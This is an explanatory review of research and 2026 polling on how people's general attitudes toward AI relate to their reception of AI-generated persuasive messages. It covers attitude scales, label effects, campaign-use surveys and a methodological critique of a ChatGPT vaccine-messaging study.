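# Public attitudes toward AI-generated persuasive content, and whether general views of AI shape how it is received

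## What is being asked and how researchers measure it

AI-generated persuasive content is text, audio or video made wholly or partly by an AI system and intended to change what people think or do. Examples include a vaccination leaflet that a health agency drafts with a chatbot and a political advertisement with a synthetic voice. Many recipients already have an opinion of AI. The question is whether that opinion affects how they judge the message, for example whether someone who dislikes AI rates a leaflet lower because AI wrote it, or an enthusiast rates it higher.

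Researchers who measured both people's general opinion of AI and their ratings of AI-generated persuasive messages have found weak links between the two, no links, or links that depend on whether readers know that a machine wrote the text. These findings disagree partly because studies differ in what they count as an attitude to AI and what they count as a lower opinion of a message.

### Attitudes toward AI and the scales that measure them

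A general attitude toward AI is a person's overall favourable or unfavourable view of the technology. Trust in AI as a source is narrower, meaning a willingness to rely on AI for a particular kind of information, such as advice on vaccines. Views of AI-written messages concern whether the text reads well or whether it is honest to send it. A hospital worker might welcome software that reads scans, refuse to take dosage advice from a chatbot and find a machine-written condolence letter offensive. Researchers often measure the general attitude and then discuss the results as if they had measured one of the narrower opinions.

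People's general attitudes toward AI are related to some extent to their views of specific uses. Schepman and Rodway (2020), in *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, found that people's comfort with specific applications strongly predicted their general attitude. But the same respondents viewed AI favourably in data-heavy fields such as astronomy and unfavourably in medical treatment and psychological counselling, a difference that an overall score does not show.

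The scale in that paper's title, the GAAIS, is one of the two that matter most here. It has twenty statements, which respondents rate on five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Twelve are positive ("I am impressed by what Artificial Intelligence can do") and eight are negative ("I find Artificial Intelligence sinister"). Researchers score the negative statements in reverse, so that a higher number means a friendlier view, and average each set separately. Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, advise against combining the two averages into one total.

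The answers of their 304 British respondents show why. A statistical model with two dimensions fitted the answers much better than a model with one, and the two dimensions correlated at only 0.40, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. On average, respondents were very impressed by AI (4.4 out of 5) but leaned towards agreeing that it is used to spy on people. Schepman and Rodway (2026) kept the two halves in a newer ten-item version, which they tested on a representative British sample of 500 in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*. They describe public attitudes as ambivalent.

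The AI Attitude Scale, or AIAS-4, is much shorter. Respondents rate four statements from 1 to 10: that AI will improve their life, that it will improve their work, that they will use it in future, and that it is positive for humanity. The first draft had a fifth statement, "I think AI technology is a threat to humans". Grassini (2023), in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, dropped it because answers to it correlated only weakly (0.15 to 0.34) with answers to the others among 230 British adults. Grassini suggests that the item may measure fear of AI rather than general opinion of it.

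The meaning of "sceptic" depends on the scale. A sceptic on the AIAS-4 is someone who expects little good from AI, while a sceptic on the negative half of the GAAIS is someone who worries about it. A person who uses a chatbot every day but fears where the technology is heading would count as a supporter on the first and a sceptic on the second, so two studies of "people who dislike AI" could reach opposite results without contradicting each other. The direction of scoring can also differ. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023), a study of anti-vaping messages, used the eight negative GAAIS items without reversing them, so a high score there means hostility to AI.

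Neither scale contains a statement about writing or persuasion. Schepman and Rodway collected the GAAIS answers described above in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and told respondents that AI could mean computers, robots or other hardware. Grassini's respondents read about chatbots and grammar checkers beforehand, but the four statements they rated are just as broad. Such breadth is common in the field. Gnambs et al. (2025) observe that another well-regarded scale, the ATTARI-12, measures attitudes to AI without reference to any specific context. Answers to broad questions can also reflect opinions about things other than AI. In the 2022 GAAIS study, people who distrusted corporations had consistently more negative attitudes to AI, so a low score may partly reflect their view of the companies that sell it.

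### What counts as a lower opinion of a message

Studies in this area most often measure perceived effectiveness, a reader's own judgement of how convincing a message is. The wording of the questions varies, and this can change the ratings. Lim and Schmälzle had readers rate statements about themselves, such as "This message discourages me from wanting to vape". Parents in *The doctor knows or the evidence shows*, a study of messages recommending COVID-19 vaccination for children, also judged whether a quotation would persuade other parents. A reader who finds a message weak but expects it to persuade others would give it a low rating on the first kind of question and a high rating on the second.

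Argument strength is a related but broader measure. *Perceived effectiveness rating scales applied to insomnia help-seeking messages* describes a widely used scale by Zhao and colleagues as having seven components, including believability, importance and agreement. Because agreement is one component, a reader who already favours vaccination will tend to give a pro-vaccine argument a high score whoever wrote it.

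Credibility is harder to define and measure. *Believing in Credibility Measures*, a review of 259 quantitative studies published between 1951 and 2018, found no consensus on how to do either. Most researchers do distinguish the credibility of a message from that of its source and its medium. For news, *Measuring message credibility* proposes that readers rate how accurate, authentic and believable the content is. The authenticity rating becomes a problem when the content is AI-generated, because a reader who learns that a machine wrote a first-person appeal may consider it inauthentic by definition while accepting every fact in it.

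Attitude change, the difference between a person's position on an issue before and after a message, is the direct measure of persuasion. It costs more to collect than a rating, so researchers often use ratings instead. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results), reports a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases, after correcting for imprecise measurement. This moderate correlation means that people who found a message convincing also tended to hold the view it argued for. It doesn't show that the better-rated of two messages changes more minds, since people who already agree may rate both highly.

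Measured attitudes are a safer guide than readers' ratings of a message to what people go on to do. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* cites a meta-analysis by O'Keefe of 317 studies that each compared two messages. The two messages differed in the same direction on attitudes and behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons, and on intentions and behaviour in 102 of 109. Ratings still have some value, but an AI-written text that readers rate lower may still have persuaded them as much as a human-written one would.

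### Who wrote the message, and who readers think wrote it

A label is a statement to readers about who or what wrote a message. Researchers can use true and false labels in an experiment to separate the effect of the actual source from that of the labelled source. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with relationship advice. They took 50 texts by people and 50 by the language model GPT-4, and gave each participant five at random. They told one group that humans had written the advice, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing about authorship, regardless of who had written the texts. This design lets researchers test separately whether readers prefer the AI's writing and whether they object to the idea of an AI author. If every label were true, comparing the average responses to AI and human texts would mix the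 two effects.

Festor and colleagues removed 288 of the 931 people who started the first experiment because they could not correctly recall what they had been told about authorship. This exclusion makes sense, since a label can affect only readers who take it in. But the remaining groups were unequal in size (268 with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with none), and if people who failed the recall check differ from those who passed, the groups may no longer be as similar as random assignment made them.

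In a blind rating, readers are told nothing about who or what wrote the text. Their attitudes to AI have little chance to affect the rating, because readers who don't know AI was involved can't hold that against the text. Attitudes and ratings could still be linked in two ways. People who like AI may have grown used to the even, orderly prose of chatbots, or may have preferred such prose all along. Readers may also guess that a machine wrote the text and react to that guess.

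Suspicion that a text is AI-written is a practical problem, because readers have some ability to tell. The advice texts in the relationship study came from an earlier project in which other people had rated how human each text seemed, from 1 (definitely AI) to 5 (definitely human). Festor and colleagues picked the 50 most human-seeming texts from each source, written under instructions to sound human, but the people's texts still scored 4.87 and the model's 4.40. A researcher who wants to rule suspicion out has to ask readers, after they have rated the text, who they think wrote it.

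Blind ratings can also correlate with attitudes to AI when neither route is operating. In the 2022 GAAIS study, people who trusted others in general took a more positive view of AI's benefits. Trusting people may well give higher ratings to any health leaflet. If they do, positive attitudes to AI will correlate with approval of the leaflet without causing it.

### Correlation, main effect and interaction

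In a hypothetical study, 100 fans of AI and 100 sceptics, sorted by their scores on an attitude scale, rate the same AI-written message from 1 to 7. A random half of each group sees the words "written by AI" above the message.

| Average rating (invented) | No label | "Written by AI" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 5.5 | 5.3 | −0.2 |
| Sceptics | 4.7 | 3.9 | −0.8 |
| Both groups | 5.1 | 4.6 | −0.5 |

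Fans give higher ratings than sceptics, 5.4 against 4.3 averaged across the columns, so attitude and rating are correlated. The bottom row shows the label's main effect, its average effect on everyone, which is a drop of half a point. Researchers call such a drop an AI penalty. The interaction is the difference between the two groups' changes, −0.8 minus −0.2, or −0.6. The label lowers ratings more among sceptics, so attitude to AI is a moderator, a characteristic of the reader that makes an effect larger or smaller.

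Suppose the sceptics who saw the label had given 4.5 instead of 3.9. Sceptics would still rate the message lower than fans, so there would still be a correlation, and the label would still lower ratings by 0.2, so there would still be a main effect. But these two results wouldn't show that sceptics mark the message down for being written by AI, because they would rate it 0.8 below fans with or without the label. They may be harsh markers, or dislike the topic. Of the three quantities, only the interaction, which would now be zero, distinguishes this case from the previous one.

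Many studies do not include this test. Some correlate attitudes with ratings of labelled texts but have no unlabelled baseline. Others use the attitude score as a covariate, a variable that accounts for overall differences between people, as Festor and colleagues did with the AIAS-4. A covariate shows whether people who favour AI rate everything higher, but testing whether the label affects them and sceptics differently requires adding the interaction between label and attitude to the model. Including a label that names a human author also helps, since sceptics might react badly to any label.

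Interactions are also hard to detect. If individual ratings in the invented study vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error (the typical size of chance fluctuation) is about 0.17 for the label's main effect and 0.34 for the interaction. The penalty of 0.5 would be nearly three standard errors from zero. The interaction of 0.6, although larger, would be less than two and would miss the usual threshold for significance. In this design, a researcher needs four times as many people to measure the interaction as precisely as the main effect. A small study that reports "no significant moderation" may have had too few participants to detect it.

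Even a clear interaction needs careful interpretation, because researchers randomly assign the label but not people's attitudes toward AI. In both of Grassini's samples, women scored roughly 0.8 points lower than men on the ten-point scale. A difference between fans and sceptics will therefore partly reflect a difference between men and women unless the analysis accounts for gender.

### What theory predicts

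Research on source credibility starts from the finding that what people think of a source affects how they judge its message. Dual-process models, the best known being the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, explain when this happens. Readers weigh the arguments if they have the motivation and knowledge to do so, and otherwise rely on cues such as the author's identity. An AI label would be such a cue, and a sceptic would treat it as a reason for doubt. Kumkale and colleagues, in a meta-analysis of source credibility, reason that prior attitudes and knowledge weaken a source's influence because people consider them a more valid basis for judgement. Sceptics should then penalise AI authorship most on unfamiliar subjects, and less on subjects such as vaccination, where many adults already have a position. However, a distrusted label may also prompt a sceptic to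 read more closely, which favours a well-argued text.

Research on algorithms offers two opposite predictions about how an AI label affects ratings of content. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's output where people would accept a human's, implies that the label lowers ratings. Lim and Schmälzle summarise earlier findings as mild to moderate aversion. Algorithm appreciation, a preference for the machine's output, implies that the label raises ratings, and Grassini notes that researchers have reported it in certain contexts. Both predictions concern the label's average effect. Neither implies an interaction between the label and people's general views of AI unless a general dislike of AI drives the aversion. It need not, because someone enthusiastic about AI can still think that a letter of condolence should come from a person.

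Persuasion knowledge is the understanding people develop of how others try to influence them. When people recognise an attempt to persuade them, they may resist it by arguing against the message or by bolstering the view they already hold. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* compares these two strategies. They could affect ratings of the argument differently, since counterarguing should lower those ratings, while readers who bolster might concede that the argument is good but keep their view. If people who are sceptical of AI take an AI label as a sign of manipulation, they should resist more than people who favour AI. This seems more likely for a product review that passes as a neutral opinion than for a public health poster, whose purpose is obvious with or without a label.

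The last prediction, from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, gives the least reason to expect a strong link. Their principle of compatibility holds that an attitude predicts a judgement or an action well when both are equally specific. *Population psychology* reports an early test in which 270 married women in the American Midwest answered questions about family planning. The less closely a measure of attitude matched the specificity of the intention it was meant to predict, the weaker the correlation was, and attitude to the particular act predicted better than broader measures did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action* (Schulze and Wittmann, 2003) later examined compatibility as a moderator across 27 studies.

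An opinion about whether AI is good for humanity is much broader than a rating of one paragraph about the flu vaccine. On this principle, the two should be weakly related even if readers do rate a text lower because AI wrote it. Trust in AI as a source of vaccine advice should predict the rating better, while the general attitude should better predict a person's average response to many AI-written messages on many subjects. A null result with the GAAIS or the AIAS-4 could therefore mean either that readers' views of AI do not matter or that the questions were too broad to measure the views that do. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to measure both the general and the narrow attitude in the same people.

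## What people tell surveys about AI and AI-made persuasion

Pollsters have asked a lot about AI in general and less about messages that AI helped to write. By the principle of compatibility, answers to the general questions should be a poor guide to how someone receives a particular leaflet or advertisement, but they do show how many people view AI unfavourably and who those people are. The questions about AI-assisted messages are more relevant, but nearly all of them ask people to imagine a message instead of showing them one.

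### General views of AI

In the United States, negative views outnumber positive ones however pollsters put the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys from 2026 for the research site Our World in Data. All five used random samples of adults. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can mislead badly. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while the Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the same question to a random sample. Four of the five surveys gave these results:

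| Survey (2026) | Adults | Choice offered | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | – | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | nearly 40% | about half | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, October | 2,545 | Bad or good for society | 57% | – | 42% |

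The fifth, by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, pointed the same way. The share of positive answers ranges from 9% to 42%, largely because Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer and many people chose it. Ipsos also offered one in a separate poll, *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. A majority of Americans in that poll called AI's effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. Strong enthusiasm is rare even without a middle answer. In the October poll, 2% called AI "extremely" good for society and 17% extremely bad. A researcher who splits an American sample into fans and sceptics will therefore count many lukewarm people as fans.

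In Pew Research Center's surveys, most of the increase in concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share who are more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and then stayed between 50% and 52%. The share who are more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Gallup's question shows a later increase in negative views. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share who see more harm than good had been 31% a year before.

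Many people also object to the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted on 24–28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that Pew found nearly the same share, 63%, in February. But 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure", and only 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, people without a firm opinion may have chosen about right or too slow, which would mean that its less worried respondents include many who had not thought about the issue.

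### Differences by party, age, sex, country and use

Democrats were more negative than Republicans in all the 2026 polls that reported results by party, though the size of the gap varied widely by question.

| Question (2026) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June) | 71% | 66% |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% |
| AI is bad for society (Ipsos, October) | 63% | 47% |
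| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% |

The Ipsos figures come from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The two sets of figures from the polling company YouGov come from its early-summer poll with *The Economist* (2026) and from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel.

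The gap ran the other way in 2021 and 2023, when the share of people mainly concerned about AI was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By June 2025 the parties were level. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports both findings from Pew's data. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, also concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. This reversal complicates comparisons between experiments from different years, because American sceptics of AI leaned Republican in 2023 and lean Democratic in 2026. Since the parties also differ over vaccination, a link between attitudes to AI and ratings of a pro-vaccine message could change direction over those years even if people's reactions to AI authorship stayed the same.

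Younger adults tend to be more negative about AI than older ones. In the October Ipsos poll, 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those 40 and over. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a similar age difference in the AP-NORC poll. YouGov's early-summer poll was an exception, with 28% of respondents under 45 saying the pace of AI was about right, compared with 18% of older respondents. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes cooled most among young adults this year.

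Published summaries give less attention to differences between men and women. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully to racing countries such as China, and women were more likely than men to hold this view. This is consistent with women's lower scores on Grassini's attitude scale.

The link between using AI and liking it depends on whether one compares individuals or age groups. The most frequent users have highly positive opinions of AI, according to the polling firm Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), but they are a small group. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, as summarised in AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly*, 66% of people aged 18 to 29 used chatbots, compared with 49% of all adults, yet 48% of that age group expected AI to harm society. Both findings can hold if the most frequent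 users in each generation like AI best while the younger generation is warier overall. An experimenter who recruits students, or treats chatbot use as a stand-in for approval, may therefore misjudge who likes AI.

Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern it named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (reported in Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). In Ipsos' 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Pew's survey of 37 countries found a mix of concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality (reported in Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Most experiments in this field have used participants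 from the US or Britain, where the public is unusually sceptical of AI.

### Trust in AI as a source of information

Even where general concern about AI is high, people accept some uses more than others. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports on the June 2026 survey in which 52% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI. Respondents were fairly open to AI translating for patients and doing administrative work, but 60% were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. In the Annenberg survey, even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% thought the government had regulated it too little, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*.

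Few Americans have much confidence in what AI tells them, but their trust in some other sources is also low. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, found that 9% had high confidence in the accuracy of information from AI, chatbots or search results, while 49% had little or none. In the same survey, only 13% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the federal government's information about elections and politics, and 16% in its information about health care. About half said that each party's campaign messages are rarely or never based on facts. A voter who distrusts a campaign email written by AI might therefore distrust one written by a human volunteer just as much.

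Surveys of the sources people consult also suggest reluctance to use AI. Eight percent of US adults use chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). AP-NORC's September figure is higher, at 21%, but it includes people who only planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

People often read AI text without choosing to consult AI, though. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a survey of 1,568 likely voters commissioned by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation. Only 11% had turned to an AI tool for election information during the campaign, but about four in ten had got such information from an AI-generated summary at the top of their search results. Of those, 53% knew that AI had written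 it. The rest had no reason to apply their opinion of AI to the text, much like study participants who rate a text without knowing its source.

### Campaign messages and advertising

The same survey of likely voters asked about specific ways a campaign might use AI, each with and without a disclosure notice.

| Use of AI by a campaign | Unacceptable if undisclosed | Unacceptable if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
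| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
| Voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and text messages | 51% | 46% |

Disclosure reduces disapproval by two to five points, whereas disapproval is more than forty points higher for a fake video than for an email. Most voters seem to object to deception rather than to AI as such. Without a parallel question about a video faked with an actor and ordinary editing software, it is unclear how much of the 95% disapproval is about AI. Likely voters were split roughly in half on written persuasion, which is what most experiments test.

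The survey company Verasight found a comparable split among 1,000 US adults in May 2026. In *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 44.7% said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they discovered that the campaign had used AI to write its website, advertising and canvassing scripts, 44.3% said it would make no difference, and 11.0% said they would be more likely to support the candidate. The word "discovered" may have inflated the first figure, since it suggests that the campaign had been hiding something. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a similar exercise in which Pew asked people to imagine learning that AI was involved in seven different cases. Reactions to all seven leaned negative, but many people had no opinion either way.

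Support for labels is much broader than disapproval. In the Verasight poll, 73.7% wanted campaigns always to disclose AI-written messages, and another 17.9% wanted disclosure for images, audio and video or for misleading content. Only 3.5% opposed any requirement. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that 57% of voters in its own poll called disclosure of AI-generated content very important to them. Wanting a label does not necessarily mean intending to penalise the labelled content. In the Verasight poll, 55.3% said that AI use would not make them less likely to support the candidate, so at least 29% of respondents must have held this view while also wanting disclosure every time.

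The best-known figures on commercial advertising come from a Harris Poll presented at the 2026 Cannes Lions advertising festival. Seventy-eight percent of consumers said AI makes ads feel less authentic, 73% said that suspecting an ad came from AI would lower their trust in it, and 63% said a brand's heavy use of AI in its marketing would discourage them from buying from it. The news report *Poll finds AI labels can undercut trust in advertising* (2026) gives no sample size, country or question wording, so these percentages deserve less weight than the others here. Its headline is also misleading, because the 73% figure concerns ads people suspect are AI-generated, not ads labelled as such. People who discover for themselves that an ad is synthetic may feel tricked in a way that an open label would avoid.

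A poll by Scripps News and Talker Research in October 2026 asked voters about experience instead of intentions, and about four in ten said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. A more precise figure isn't possible because the result was published in two versions. *40% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) appeared on Scripps' national news site on 14 October, and a Kansas City station in the same group carried the article that day as *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026). The station's copy is time-stamped just over an hour later, and its web address still contains the number 40, which suggests that an editor revised the figure upwards.

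Even an exact percentage of people who say an AI ad fooled them would be hard to interpret, because people cannot report a deception they never noticed, and some may have mistaken a genuine ad for a fake. In a Pew study of September 2025, cited in Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026), more than half of Americans were not confident that they could detect AI-generated content. In AP-NORC's summer survey, only 20% said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. In a Marist University poll of March 2026, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterm elections. Voters who expect deceptive AI content but doubt they can detect it may also suspect messages that people wrote themselves.

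### Suspected exposure, confidence in elections and tolerance

In *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Labarre and Christoffersen (2026) examined which attitudes accompany such suspicion. They surveyed 1,003 US adults during the 2024 presidential election and 1,059 after it. For both samples they used quotas, recruiting set numbers of people from different groups to resemble the population. They asked respondents how often they had come across campaign material they suspected was synthetic, how confident they were in election results, and how far they would tolerate such material from candidates.

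In both surveys, people who reported more frequent exposure had less confidence in elections. Fake material might erode confidence, but someone who already believes that elections are crooked also has more reason to suspect what they see. Both surveys were cross-sectional, with respondents questioned only once, so the results could not show which came first. The answers also measured how often people suspected they had seen synthetic material, not how much they had really seen.

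Tolerance of AI in campaigns followed a different pattern. It had no independent association with confidence in elections, but was lower among people more familiar with technology and higher among those who distrust professional news media. Both of these last two results are counterintuitive, and the surveys do not establish the reasons. Although Civiqs' frequent AI users like AI in general, familiarity with technology may make people more aware of what the tools can fake. People who distrust the news may see less difference between a fabricated clip and ordinary reporting, or may resent the journalists who complain about such clips. The surveys make it unlikely that a single disposition to trust or distrust explains both how people regard elections and what they will accept from a campaign.

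### From survey answers to reactions

People who answer negatively about AI may have worries that are unrelated to writing. When ABC News and its partners asked about particular dangers in October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 33% that it would cause human extinction. Someone who fears that AI will eliminate trucking jobs has no obvious reason to find an AI-written paragraph about flu vaccines unclear or unconvincing. Question wording can also change what respondents have in mind. In 2021 Pew referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech and pictures as examples. Later respondents read only "artificial intelligence" and may have thought of chatbots, data centres or deepfakes.

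Hypothetical questions also have the weakness of putting AI in the foreground. A respondent who is told only that a campaign used AI has nothing else to judge. A voter with the actual leaflet also sees the party, the candidate and the promise about taxes. For a committed supporter, the use of AI would have to outweigh all of these before the stated 44.7% could turn into lost votes. Answering "less likely" in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, and it can be a way of registering disapproval.

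People also use technologies they disapprove of. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who wants AI regulated and worries about its effects on children, but regularly uses it to create assignments. Similarly, people may be persuaded by AI-made content even if they disapprove of it. In Axios's *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, says an ad's emotional impact can persist even when voters recognise it as synthetic. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real footage in a Utah Valley University study. A poll cannot detect this discrepancy because it records how people expect to react. The 73% who said they would trust a suspected AI ad less never had to pick one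 out or decide whether to believe it.

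## Blind ratings: when readers do not know AI wrote the message

Blind ratings record how people react to a text when they do not know who or what wrote it. Few researchers have compared blind ratings of persuasive messages with the same readers' opinions of AI. The most direct comparison comes from a small study of vaccine messages.

### A comparison of vaccine messages

Gullison and Fu (2025), in *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, asked whether ChatGPT could help small public health departments that cannot afford a communications team. They collected six tweets about vaccination from sources including the World Health Organization, a local health department and a private individual. Messages that ChatGPT wrote from scratch had seemed formulaic to them, so they told it to make each tweet "more interesting" using at most five extra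 words. The new versions were more enthusiastic and urgent, with phrases such as "Don't wait!" and extra exclamation marks.

Gullison and Fu recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 10 cents each. They described the survey as a study of vaccination messages and did not mention AI. For each of the six pairs, participants chose the more convincing version and rated from 1 to 5 how much more convincing it was. The researchers scored choices of the ChatGPT version as positive and choices of the original as negative, so scores ranged from −5 to 5. Only at the end did they reveal that ChatGPT had worked on half of the messages. They then asked participants to rate, on a slider from −3 to 3, how knowing this would affect their opinion of a message. After removing duplicate responses, suspected bots and people who failed an attention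 check, they analysed 138 responses, although their methods section gives the number as 136.

The forced choice avoids a problem with separate ratings. Trusting people tend to view AI more favourably and might also rate any vaccine message highly, but that generosity does not affect which of two versions of the same message they choose.

On average, participants preferred the ChatGPT versions by 0.107 points, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.46). The abstract nonetheless describes these versions as "rated slightly higher". The published mean and test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, which the paper does not report. The true average could therefore slightly favour either version, but it is unlikely to favour ChatGPT by as much as half a point. Scores peaked near −4 and 4, so the near-zero average does not mean that participants were indifferent.

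Participants reacted well to learning that ChatGPT had been involved, giving an average slider answer of 1.56. There were 122 positive answers, 8 negative ones and 8 at zero. But the participants who answered most favourably had preferred the ChatGPT versions only slightly more than the others had. The correlation between a participant's average message score and slider answer was 0.064 (p = 0.458). Gullison and Fu suggest that even this small positive correlation, if real, might arise because people who approve of ChatGPT like its style.

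### What the missing correlation can rule out

The study may have been too small to detect a link. The estimates that follow are also calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.10 to 0.23. At the upper end, people's views of ChatGPT would account for about 5% of the variation in their message scores. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of this size would have had about a 65% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 would require about 780 people. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong link among people like these participants, but poor evidence against a weak one.

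The participants' views were also unusually uniform. Eighty-eight per cent of the slider answers were positive, and only eight people said that ChatGPT's involvement would lower their opinion. When views vary this little, a link that would appear in a more mixed sample can go undetected. If views in the general population were twice as widely spread as in this sample, and the same straight-line relationship held throughout, the sample's correlation of 0.064 would correspond to about 0.13 in the population, and the upper limit of 0.23 to about 0.42. Nobody knows the true ratio, but the American polls from 2026 suggest that sceptics are far more common than they were in this study.

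The polls and the slider measured different things, however. Gullison and Fu refer to "views on ChatGPT", but they asked participants how knowing about ChatGPT's role would influence their opinion of a message. Participants were therefore predicting their own response to a label, not reporting a general attitude toward AI. They also answered just after learning that the researchers had used ChatGPT, which may have encouraged polite answers.

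By the principle of compatibility, a question about AI-written messages should predict ratings of such messages better than a question about AI in general. But the question concerns readers who know that AI was involved, and these participants did not know while rating. Even if the correlation were zero, the same people could still rate the messages lower once they saw a label. Gullison and Fu acknowledge that the results might differ if participants knew in advance which messages involved ChatGPT, but they still advise that negative views of ChatGPT "should not be a major concern" in messages for the general public. This advice depends on the slider answers, since no participant rated a message knowing that ChatGPT had worked on it.

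A grant from Merck Sharp & Dohme, a vaccine manufacturer, supported the research. The company has an interest in effective vaccine messages, but no obvious stake in whether people's opinions of AI predict how they rate the messages. Gullison and Fu released the paper as a preprint in April 2025, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

### The order of the messages

Participants' preferences depended far more on which message came first in a pair than on whether ChatGPT was used. In the four pairs where the ChatGPT version came first, participants preferred it by an average of 0.79 points. In the two where it came second, they preferred the original by 1.21 points. Gullison and Fu suggest that people may favour whichever message they see first, or that participants may not have been answering properly.

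Their account of how they set the order is inconsistent. They write that they randomised it, but if each participant had seen a random order, every ChatGPT version would have come first for about half of them, and they could not have compared four "first" messages with two "second" ones. They also suggest in their limitations section that future studies "might randomize the order". Most likely, they assigned an order to each pair once and showed it to everyone.

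Because the ChatGPT versions came first twice as often as second, a preference for whichever version came first would raise their overall score. Giving the two positions equal weight changes the average from 0.107 to about −0.21, a slight lean towards the originals. Coming first also appears to have raised a version's score by about one point, over nine times the overall preference for ChatGPT. Both calculations are rough, and neither is in the paper. The originals may have been better in the two pairs where they came first, and six messages are too few to separate the effect of position from the quality of the writing.

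Careless answers could also have distorted the correlation. A participant who always clicked the first message with a strength of 4 would have an average score of 1.33 in ChatGPT's favour, whatever they thought of the text. If such participants also tended to push the final slider to the right, they would create a positive correlation between views of ChatGPT and message scores. Careless answers unrelated to the slider would instead obscure a real link. The 10-cent payment gave people little reason to read carefully, and careless participants can still pass an attention check.

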